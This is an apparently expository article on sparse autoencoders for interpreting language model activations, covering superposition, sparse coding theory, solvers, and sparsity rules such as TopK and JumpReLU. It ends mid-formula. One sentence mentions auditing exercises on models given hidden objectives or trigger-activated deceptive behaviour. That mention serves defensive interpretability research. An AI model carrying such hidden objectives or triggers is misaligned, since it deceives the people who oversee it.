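# Training objectives and scaling of sparse autoencoders for language model activations

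## Activations, features and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each state, which is a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one property that the language model represents, such as the language of the text or the presence of a court citation, so that a person can read the state one property at a time. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal computations. Two papers established the method for language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied the small open Pythia models, and *Towards Monosemanticity*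 (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies.

### Activations and neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the stream after a given layer as the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all attention modules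 and MLPs so far. An autoencoder can take its data from the residual stream, from the output of one module, or from inside an MLP. In the two Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, a residual-stream activation has 512 or 1,024 numbers.

Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate of such a vector separately, which is a reason to try interpreting the coordinates one at a time. Researchers call these coordinates neurons. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

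A large attempt to describe neurons one by one had limited success. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. About 1,000 descriptions, roughly one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, according to the news site The Decoder. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, so the low scores are partly due to GPT-4 rather than the neurons.

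There is even less reason to expect readable coordinates in the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that rotating every vector that enters the stream, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it, would change every coordinate but leave the model's computation the same. Since no set of axes is special, a meaningful unit could lie along any direction.

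### Directions and superposition

That thought leads to the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents properties as directions in activation space. Call such a property a feature, let g_j be the direction of feature j, and let a_j be its strength on the current input. Then an activation x is approximately a weighted sum:

x ≈ a_1 g_1 + a_2 g_2 + a_3 g_3 + …

The best-known early evidence for linearly represented features came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Elhage and colleagues suggest the same should hold inside large networks, because most of a network's arithmetic is linear and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature with a single weighted sum. The feature may still be a complicated function of the text, since only the last step, from feature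 strengths to activation, has to be linear.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is much harder to refute, because a search for a direction may fail only because researchers looked for the wrong property. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers used to distinguish black stones from white in its activations were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the classifiers were instead used to identify which stones belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a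 useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

An activation space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. A model with m or fewer features could give each its own, so representing features as directions does not by itself explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. In superposition, a model represents more features than the activation has dimensions, using directions that overlap. When feature directions outnumber neurons, each neuron has to take part in several features, which makes it polysemantic. Polysemanticity can also have other causes.

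The overlap has a cost. Measure the strength of one feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, and the result also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. Two facts keep it tolerable, and the first is geometric. For n unit directions in m dimensions, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a classical lower bound on the worst overlap between any two of them, measured by the absolute cosine of their angle:

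√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

High-dimensional spaces can hold many directions that are almost perpendicular. Among any three directions in a plane, at least one pair must have an overlap of 0.5 or more. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, that lower bound drops to about 0.04. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when a linear readout must be able to recover each one.

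The second fact is that features are sparse. Most are absent from most tokens, and absent features do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. The recovery step ended in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes some of the interference. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. This shows that superposition can arise in training. The claim that it is common in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

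### The autoencoder

Suppose both hypotheses are true of some layer. Each activation is then a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, but nobody knows the directions or the strengths, and the only data are the activations. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to work out both. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form, which has an encoder and a decoder:

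z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The input x is an activation of m numbers. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from x and multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc. Each of the matrix's n rows yields one number, which measures how strongly the activation points along that row. The encoder then adds a second offset, b_enc, to these n numbers, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder multiplies the resulting n numbers by the matrix W_dec, which has n columns of m numbers each, and adds b_pre back. Its output x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

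Each of the n units in the middle is called a latent, and the list z of their strengths on one input is the code for that input. A latent's direction in activation space is its column of W_dec, called an atom. Together, the columns form the dictionary, whose width is n. The width is usually several times m, to allow for more features than dimensions. The number of non-zero entries in a code is its L0, which researchers normally average over many inputs. When they fix this number in advance, they often call it k.

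Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Gao and colleagues report it divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the baseline. The second term is the sum of the latents' strengths, weighted by the constant λ. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the second term, the network could reproduce its inputs without disentangling anything.

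The penalty uses the sum of strengths in place of L0, the number of non-zero entries in z, because L0 stays constant under small changes in z. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. However, the sum can be lowered without switching off any latent. Halving every strength in the code and doubling the length of every atom halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, implementations usually hold each atom at length one.

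Sparse autoencoders vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their analysis on those with 4,096. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses publicly released autoencoders of a more typical size, one for each of the 26 layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Each has 16,384 latents, of which about 100 are active on a typical token. Together they have 425,984 latents, compared with the model's 239,616 MLP neurons.

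Much of the literature calls latents "features", which implies that the language model represents something along each latent's direction. A feature is a property that the model represents, whether or not anyone has trained an autoencoder on it. Latents are produced by training the autoencoder, and some may not match anything the model represents. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished the two in their notation. They assumed a set of unknown "ground truth network features" and hoped that the dictionary would contain, for each one, an atom pointing in nearly the same direction. This has to be tested empirically, which is hard for a real language model because there is no list of true features to compare with.

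### Three directions in a plane

A case with two dimensions and three atoms is small enough to check by hand. Take three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (−1/2, √3/2), d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The directions d1, d2 and d3 sum to zero. Let the activation be 2·d1, the point (2, 0), and set the offsets to zero. The code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs it exactly. So does (3, 1, 1), because the extra d1 + d2 + d3 adds nothing, and so does every code of the form (2 + t, t, t) with t ≥ 0. An objective with only reconstruction error therefore scores all these codes equally. Adding the sparsity term makes (2, 0, 0) score better than (3, 1, 1), because (2, 0, 0) has one active latent and a penalty of 2λ, while (3, 1, 1) has three active latents and a penalty of 5λ.

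The same ambiguity is far worse at realistic sizes. With 4,096 atoms for 512 neurons, exact reconstruction imposes 512 equations on 4,096 unknowns, so the code has at least 3,584 degrees of freedom. Bricken and colleagues observe that recovering the longer vector from the shorter one would be impossible without knowing that the longer one is sparse.

An encoder can find the right code here in one pass if the rows of W_enc are the three directions themselves. Their products with the activation are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into (2, 0, 0). But this encoder fails when two latents are active. If the activation is 2·d1 + d2, the three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the encoder returns (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the second latent and understates the first. The error comes from the encoder, since the same dictionary reconstructs the activation exactly with the code (2, 1, 0).

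The sparsest code can also be wrong. Suppose the language model had three features along these directions, and on some token their strengths were 3, 1 and 1. The activation would again be (2, 0), and the sparsest code would have one active feature instead of three. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case in which all three features are equally strong. The activation is then zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one on which all three features are absent. Preferring sparse codes therefore assumes something about how the model's features behave, and it recovers the correct features only where they are rare enough.

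### What a dictionary is for

People want these dictionaries for several practical jobs, including auditing and steering models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes exercises in which auditors receive a model with a hidden objective, or with deceptive behaviour that a trigger sets off, and look for the cause using behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and autoencoder tools. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by turning a latent up or down. Lee and colleagues recount the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its strength, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

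Researchers also use dictionaries for circuit analysis, which tries to trace which internal parts of a model produce a given output. Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to …", where the model should supply the name Bob. They copied latent strengths from a version of the sentence with a different name. To shift the prediction by a given amount, they needed to copy fewer latents than principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance in the data.

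All of these uses depend on the latents being related to the model's own features. The loss does not directly ensure this, because it includes only the activation, the reconstruction and the code, not the features. Gao and colleagues state that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the balance of reconstruction and sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise treat recovery of a specified structure as a separate endpoint from reconstruction and sparsity.

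That leaves open which quantities training should optimise, and over which parameters, if the aim is to find what the model represents. The sum of strengths is only one possible measure of simplicity, and squared distance counts errors in every direction equally, whether or not the language model uses that direction. Training usually fits an encoder and a dictionary together, but the example in the plane shows that a good dictionary can be paired with a poor encoder. One could instead solve for each code separately, or decompose the model's weights instead of its activations.

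## Training as sparse coding

Most researchers view a sparse autoencoder as a fast, approximate way to do sparse coding, a much older problem. Sparse coding means finding a dictionary and, for each input, a code with few non-zero entries, so that the dictionary and codes together reconstruct the data. The best argument for this view is that superposition, if it occurs, produces exactly the kind of data that sparse coding assumes. Bricken and colleagues call the two problems mathematically identical. Researchers can therefore use thirty years of sparse coding algorithms, along with theorems about when the true dictionary can be found.

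### From signals to language models

Early work used dictionaries that researchers chose in advance. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced matching pursuit, which builds a code for a signal, such as sound, one atom at a time. It picks the atom that best matches the signal, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. For the activation 2·d1 + d2 from the example in the plane, with only positive strengths allowed, matching pursuit first assigns d1 a strength of 1.5, then d2 a strength of 0.75. After two steps it has found the right atoms but understated both strengths. Researchers accept such shortcuts because computing the best expansion is NP-hard (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994, *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*), so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

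In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field learned the dictionary itself from data. They wanted to explain why certain cells in the visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs, minimising the squared error plus a cost for spreading activity over many atoms. For each patch they solved for the strengths of the atoms with the dictionary held fixed, and they adjusted the dictionary every hundred patches. After about 400,000 patches, most atoms were small oriented patterns much like those the cells respond to. Principal components of similar patches looked nothing like these atoms. When Olshausen and Field trained on artificial images built from known sparse components, some of them overlapping, the learned atoms matched those components. Their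 follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), gave particular attention to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions.

*K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) related this alternation to K-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to fit its points. This amounts to sparse coding with one active atom per data point, whose strength must be one. K-SVD allows several active atoms with any strengths. It finds the codes with any pursuit method, then updates the atoms together with their strengths, which speeds up convergence.

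In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer language model from Google. They learned a single dictionary for the activations of all 12 layers and solved for each activation's code separately. One atom responded to "left" as a verb meaning "departed". At layer 4, that atom's strength alone separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a copy of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. This result covers only one word, but other atoms matched patterns that nobody had set out to find, such as measurements followed by a conversion into other units.

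The AI safety company Conjecture brought the autoencoder into this line of work in 2022 with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers generated artificial activations from known feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of strengths. The autoencoder's atoms closely matched the true directions across nearly a tenfold range of the sparsity weight λ, and for dictionaries up to eight times wider than necessary. This differed from the researchers' earlier concern that it might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when λ was too small.

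The two founding papers of 2023 presented the method as dictionary learning. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with neurons, random directions, principal components and independent components, which are directions chosen so that their strengths are statistically independent. They scored each direction much as OpenAI had scored neurons, by how well a language model's description of the direction predicted its strength. Latents scored much higher than the alternatives in early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent components, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that later features may be harder to describe from the input text alone.

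Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods before choosing the autoencoder. They chose it because it can train on billions of activations, which they thought necessary, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the language model itself cannot extract. An autoencoder's encoder resembles a model's own MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar. This argument is plausible for a single layer, but a real model can use many further layers to extract features from an activation.

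### Two nested problems

With the offset b_pre subtracted from the activations in advance, sparse coding with non-negative strengths is the following problem:

minimise over W: the average over activations x of [ min over z ≥ 0 of ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

Every column of W has length one. The factor ½ only changes the scale of λ.

The inner problem is to find the best code for one activation, given a fixed dictionary. It is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The outer problem is to find the dictionary whose best codes give the lowest average loss. It is not convex, because W multiplies codes that themselves depend on W, so training from different starting points can end in different dictionaries.

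The objective also has a statistical justification. Suppose an activation equals Wz plus Gaussian noise, and the strengths in z are independent, each with a probability that falls exponentially with its size. The code that minimises the inner objective is then the most probable code given the activation. Under these assumptions, the L1 penalty follows from the distribution of strengths and is not only a convenient substitute for counting active latents. Olshausen and Field noted a similar interpretation of their own cost, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) applies it to autoencoders.

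### Solving for one code

Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) solves the inner problem by starting from some code, usually all zeros, and improving it repeatedly. The residual x − Wz is the part of the activation that the current code does not explain. ISTA measures how strongly each atom points along the residual and adds η times that number to the atom's strength, where η is the step size. It then subtracts ηλ from every strength and sets negative results to zero:

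z_new = ReLU(z + ηWᵀ(x − Wz) − ηλ)

The added term is a gradient step on the squared error. The subtraction and the ReLU account for the penalty exactly, because they compute the non-negative v that minimises ½(v − u)² + ηλv, where u is the number produced by the gradient step. This minimiser is u − ηλ, or zero if u − ηλ is negative.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the step size η to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW. For the three directions in the plane, that limit is 2/3. Steps up to twice that size still converge, so the simpler choice η = 1 also works here.

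If λ = 0.1 and the activation is 2·d1, its inner products with the three atoms are 2, −1 and −1. Subtracting 0.1 gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and the ReLU leaves (1.9, 0, 0). A second step changes nothing, so one step solves the problem. The penalty makes the strength 1.9 instead of 2, an underestimation called shrinkage.

The activation 2·d1 + d2 takes longer:

| Step | Code |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 0, 0) |
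| 2 | (1.4, 0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (1.7, 0.6, 0) |
| 4 | (1.7, 0.75, 0) |
| Limit | (1.8, 0.8, 0) |

The first step misses d2, just as the one-pass encoder did. Once the code accounts for most of d1, the residual points towards d2 and the second latent becomes active. A latent's strength can also return to zero if later steps make it unnecessary.

FISTA, the solver that Yun and colleagues used, is a faster version of ISTA. Before each step it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change. After t steps, the objective is above its minimum by an amount at most proportional to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA.

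### The encoder as a single step

Start ISTA from z = 0, and the first step reduces to

a = ReLU(ηWᵀx − ηλ)

This has the form of an autoencoder's encoder, with encoder matrix W_enc = ηWᵀ and every entry of the offset b_enc equal to −ηλ. Cunningham and colleagues made the match closer by tying the weights, so that the encoder matrix was the transpose of the dictionary. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the one that represents it. Tying did not hurt performance on residual-stream data, but it sometimes did on activations from inside MLPs.

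Most autoencoders learn the encoder and decoder matrices separately, so the encoder can do better than an untrained first ISTA step, for example by giving each latent its own threshold. Using one trained encoder for all inputs is called amortised inference, because the computation spent on training replaces a separate search for every activation. LISTA, a 2010 design, lies between these two approaches and turns each ISTA step into a network layer with its own learned weights. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 10 to 20 such layers can match the solutions that FISTA reaches in more than 100 iterations.

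For a given dictionary and λ, an encoder's codes cannot achieve a lower value of the inner objective than the optimal codes, so the autoencoder's loss is an upper bound on the sparse-coding loss. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by predicting codes instead of solving for them. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder of this form cannot remove the gap for every sparse code. The prevailing view is that this loss of accuracy is acceptable because predicting codes makes it practical to train on billions of activations.

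### When the code is unique

Suppose someone already knows the true dictionary W. The remaining danger is that two different sparse codes produce the same activation. The restricted isometry property rules this out by requiring W to roughly preserve the lengths of sparse codes. W has the property at order s if there is a δ below 1 such that, for every z with at most s non-zero entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

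If two codes with at most k active latents gave the same activation, W would map their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the restricted isometry property at order 2k forces it to be zero, and the two codes must be the same. Finding the code with ISTA requires a smaller δ than uniqueness does, and even then the penalty shrinks the strengths of the active latents.

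The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition at order 2 with δ = 0.5, so codes with one active latent are unique. They fail it at order 4 because d1 + d2 + d3 = 0. If strengths could be negative, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) would give the same activation. The ReLU excludes the second code. In this example, every activation has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active latents, so recovery can succeed even though the guarantee does not apply.

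Dictionaries of random Gaussian numbers have the property with high probability once the number of dimensions m exceeds a constant times k·ln(n/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues work this out for a million possible features (n) with 100 active at once (k). Taking the constant as 1, they get about 920 dimensions, compared with about 20,000 if a linear readout has to recover the features. In their simulations the constant was about 2, which would raise the 920 to about 1,840, still well below the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model's activations.

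A trained dictionary is not random, however, and checking the property for a large matrix is intractable in general. Donoho and Elad (2003) gave a much weaker guarantee that researchers can check, because it needs only the largest overlap μ between any two atoms. Every code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active latents is unique. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.04, so the guarantee covers at most 12 active latents.

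### When the dictionary is unique

W is unknown, and the activations could not determine it without the assumption that the codes are sparse. For any invertible matrix M, the dictionary WM with codes M⁻¹z reconstructs the data exactly as well as W with codes z. This assumption rules out most of these alternatives, because M⁻¹z usually has many non-zero entries even when z has few. Reordering or rescaling the atoms keeps the codes sparse, but neither changes what the atoms represent.

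Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Hillar and Sommer, who showed that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary up to such changes. Variety matters because two features that always occur together in the same proportion cannot be told apart. A single atom along their combined direction would reconstruct the data equally well with one fewer active latent.

Training may not find the dictionary even if the data determine it. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, summarise a theorem that alternately estimating the codes and the dictionary recovers both, if there are enough data and the starting dictionary is already close to the true one. Nobody knows how to choose such a starting dictionary for a language model.

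Choi and colleagues also tested recovery on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms each. When the true dictionary had 3,072 atoms, the atoms learned by a standard ReLU autoencoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 atoms, the average fell to 0.37. Recovery also got worse when some atoms were much more common than others. A method that solved for each code separately recovered almost the entire dictionary in all these settings, so the autoencoder failed to extract information that was present in the activations. These results may explain why earlier simulations gave conflicting answers about whether autoencoders recover known features.

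### Which assumptions are in doubt

The argument that sparse autoencoders can recover a model's features assumes that activations are linear sums of features, that few features are active at once, that feature directions are well separated, and that features occur in varied combinations.

Linearity holds only partially at best, since features such as the days of the week have no single direction for a dictionary to recover. Sparsity is more plausible, and Bricken and colleagues note that the known examples of features suggest highly sparse variables. But no one has independently counted how many features are active on a token. An autoencoder's L0 is not an independent count, since it depends on the penalty the experimenter chose.

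The assumption that atoms are well separated is harder to defend. Simulations usually draw directions at random, which makes them almost perpendicular in high dimensions, but a language model may well give related properties similar directions. A single pair of atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.9 makes δ at least 0.9. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider correlated and hierarchical features the cases most relevant to real networks, and an encoder's errors are also largest in these cases.

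It is doubtful for a similar reason that the data contain varied combinations of properties. A token in a court citation is almost always also in a legal text, so few examples have the first property without the second. The standard objective also ignores relations between tokens. Mencattini and colleagues prove that rearranging the patches of an image does not change the loss as long as each code moves with its activation. The same holds for the tokens of a text, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic and a language.

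Conjecture's interim report found that dictionaries of different sizes agreed closely on artificial activations once they were large enough, but often learned quite different directions on activations from a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. The report listed several possible causes, including dictionaries that were too small, insufficient training, noise, and features that each correspond to a spread of directions instead of a single one. Lee Sharkey, one of its authors, later wrote that he strongly suspected insufficient training. If that was the cause, more training would fix the problem. But if features have no consistent directions, there is no true dictionary to find, even with a perfect solver.

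## Ways to enforce sparsity: L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

If insufficient training explains why dictionaries of different sizes disagreed, better training methods should bring them closer together. Since 2023, much of the work on training has gone into the rule that keeps codes sparse. The first autoencoders used the L1 penalty because L0 has no useful gradient, and the later rules are attempts to control L0 more directly. They leave the decoder alone and differ in how they turn the encoder's raw outputs into a code. These outputs are called pre-activations, one for each latent:

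u = W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc

The standard autoencoder simply applies a ReLU to u.

### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Take a single latent whose atom has length one, and an activation that lies exactly along that atom with true strength c. If the code gives the latent a strength a, the loss is

(c − a)² + λa

Its derivative, −2(c − a) + λ, is zero at a = c − λ/2. When c is below λ/2, the best non-negative choice is a = 0. With c = 1 and λ = 0.4, the best strength is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.36. The correct strength of 1 would give 0.4. So even with a perfect atom and the right latent active, the penalty makes the reconstruction 20 per cent too short, without making the code any sparser. (The ISTA example lost λ instead of λ/2 because its squared error carried a factor of ½.)

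In this simple case every active latent loses the same amount, so weak latents lose the largest fraction of their strength. A strength of 10 becomes 9.8, while 0.3 becomes 0.1. When atoms overlap, the loss also depends on which other latents are active. In the two-dimensional example, d1 lost 0.1 when active alone and 0.2 when d2 was also active, so no fixed correction for each latent would be exact.

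Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders with the ratio

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x]

where E is the average over activations. Dividing every reconstruction by γ minimises the squared error, so γ = 1 means no overall bias and γ below 1 means shrinkage. The one-latent example has γ = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. For standard autoencoders trained on the neurons of a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ increased.

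Another drawback of the L1 penalty is that researchers cannot set L0 directly, so they have to train with several values of λ and measure the L0 each one produces.

### Gated autoencoders

Shrinkage arises because the penalty applies to a latent's activation, which determines both whether the latent is active and how strongly. This is useful for limiting how many latents are active, but it biases the strength of those that are. The encoder's offset also affects both whether a latent is active and its strength. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 1 when its feature is present, but interference can push it as high as 0.3 when the feature is absent. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes the false positives, but it also reduces the correct activation from 1 to 0.7.

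The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues separates the two jobs:

gate = 1 where W_gate(x − b_pre) + b_gate > 0, and 0 elsewhere

z = gate × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_pre) + b_mag)

The multiplication is done separately for each latent. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive scale, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

The gate is a step function, which blocks gradients, so training applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of the gate's pre-activations. It also adds a second reconstruction loss that uses those values as the atoms' strengths. Because the L1 penalty shrinks these values, the second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder to keep them from altering the atoms. Unfreezing this copy made results worse.

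The second reconstruction adds about 50 per cent to the computation for each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the standard autoencoders 50 per cent more latents to keep the comparison fair. The Gated autoencoders still did better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed half as many active latents to preserve the language model's predictions equally well. On the one-layer model, their γ was close to 1. Human raters who did not know which autoencoder a latent came from found Gated and standard latents about equally interpretable.

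Correcting the strengths accounts for little of this gain. In a follow-up test, freezing a standard autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions and learning only a new scale and offset for each latent removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the benefit came from better directions, which means the L1 penalty had been distorting the dictionary as well as the codes. But the Gated design still has an L1 penalty on its gate, so researchers still have to tune λ to get the L0 they want.

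### TopK

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. They adopted a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013, which keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The TopK loss is the reconstruction error alone, so no penalty pushes the strengths down. But the encoder is still no better at separating overlapping atoms. For 2·d1 + d2 in the plane, the largest pre-activation is still 1.5, although the coefficient of d1 is 2.

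To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active for each activation, then solved for the non-negative strengths of those latents that minimized the error with the decoder fixed. This refitting raised the strengths of ReLU autoencoders on average, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. For TopK autoencoders, the changes were smaller and had no upward bias. Refitting noticeably reduced the error for both kinds, so the TopK encoder's strengths were not optimal either. But it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, which is consistent with the result for Gated autoencoders. TopK also had lower error than ReLU at the same L0, and its advantage grew with width.

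One defect is that TopK overfits to its k. Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders and changed the number of latents kept. Allowing slightly more than the training k still reduced the error, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. A likely reason is that training never corrects the strengths of latents ranked well below k, because the rule discards them. Their repair, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss with a larger budget:

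L = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the reconstruction error with k latents active. An autoencoder trained this way with k = 32 also learns to reconstruct with 128 active latents. That was enough for the error to keep falling as the number of active latents increased, across the whole range tested, though the error at k itself was slightly higher.

TopK's other defect is that it gives every token exactly k latents, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a legal argument. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would prefer to constrain the average number of latents per token.

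### BatchTopK

BatchTopK does that. For a batch of B activations, it pools all the pre-activations and keeps the Bk largest. Take two tokens and k = 2, with these pre-activations:

| Token | Pre-activations | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 0.2 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 1 |

TopK and BatchTopK both keep four values, but three of BatchTopK's four come from token A. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes TopK as choosing a separate penalty weight for each input so that exactly k latents remain, and BatchTopK as using one weight for the whole batch.

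With BatchTopK's pooled budget, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch. To avoid this after training, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) replaces the budget with a fixed threshold. This threshold is the smallest positive activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. A latent is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds the threshold, so each token's code depends only on that token.

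In the BatchTopK experiments, the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information. At the same average L0, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK did. The experiments did not test whether people found the latents easier to interpret.

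BatchTopK has only one threshold for the whole dictionary. A latent for a feature that is always weak has to exceed the same threshold as a latent for a strong one, and shifting the weak latent's offset to get it past the threshold would also change how strongly it activates.

### JumpReLU

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold θ_i for each latent:

z_i = u_i if u_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

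Strengths above the threshold pass through unchanged. With shared encoder directions, a Gated autoencoder computes the same kind of function, but the two differ in training. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalise L0 itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Every active latent now costs λ, however strong it is. In the one-latent example, leaving the latent off costs c² in squared error and turning it on costs λ, so the latent should be active when c is greater than √λ. With λ = 0.04 the cut-off is 0.2, the same as for the L1 penalty with λ = 0.4, but the strengths above it are correct:

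| True strength | L1 penalty, λ = 0.4 | L0 penalty, λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The difficulty is training the thresholds. For any single input, a small change in θ_i almost never changes the code, so the gradient is zero. The average over all inputs behaves differently. If θ_i rises slightly, latent i switches off on the few inputs whose pre-activation was just above the old threshold. Each of those inputs saves λ and gains some squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

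(D_i − λ) · p_i(θ_i)

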